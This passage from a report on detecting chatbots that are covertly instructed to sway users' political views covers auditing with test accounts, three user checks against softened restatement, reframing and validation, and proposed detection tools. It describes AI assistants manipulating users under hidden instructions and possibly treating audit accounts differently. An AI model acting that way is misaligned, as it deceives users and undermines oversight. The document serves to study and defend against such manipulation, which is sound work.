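Occasional remarks are harder to find. Basic income came up in about 3.4 percent of conversations with the hidden instruction. At that rate, an auditor would need 87 similar conversations to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. The instruction pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions, so an auditor who averaged over all accounts might conclude that the assistant was neutral. To avoid this mistake, the auditor needs accounts with known opinions.

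This design follows from the experiments, but they did not test it. It could show that a chatbot's answers had changed, but not whether the old or new ones were fairer. A company might also recognise the test accounts and treat them differently. Inspecting the system prompt and its history would be more direct, but the company would have to allow it.

### Three checks for users

A user can check for each of the three moves without knowing the chatbot's instructions.

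| Move | Check | Applied to the rent-control dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Softened restatement | Compare the restatement with your own words | "Every apartment" has become "certain cases" |
| Reframing | Ask what the original question was, and whether the new one helps answer it | The city could build more homes and still cap rents |
| Validation | Set the praise aside and ask for the opposing case | "What is the best argument for capping every rent?" |

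These checks follow from the analysis of the moves, but none of the experiments described here tested them. Researchers have tested warnings, labels, disclosure of instructions, a tutorial, and encouragement to argue.

The third check has the best indirect support, because strong arguments on opposite sides largely cancelled each other out in Chong and Druckman's framing experiments. But a chatbot instructed to oppose rent caps may make a weak case for them, so it would be safer to ask a different chatbot or read what a tenants' union has published. For the first check, the choice-blindness experiments offer only a weak hint that correcting a false version of one's view helps.

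Learning to recognise these techniques in advance might help too. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) applies inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in 1961, to conversations with AI. In this theory, people who meet a weakened argument beforehand can resist stronger ones later. The paper cites a 2010 meta-analysis in which this resistance extended to arguments the preparation had not covered. But most of that research concerns arguments, so it may not apply to softened restatement, which contains no argument.

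Software could do some of the checking. *AI Watchdog* (2026) and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) both propose interfaces that show users a chatbot's manipulative tactics. Fan and colleagues warn that automatic detectors find overt persuasion fairly easily but struggle with subtle cues. A simpler aid would keep the user's first message visible beside the chat. Researchers could test this by keeping the message visible for a random half of participants and counting how often each half corrects the chatbot's inaccurate restatements.
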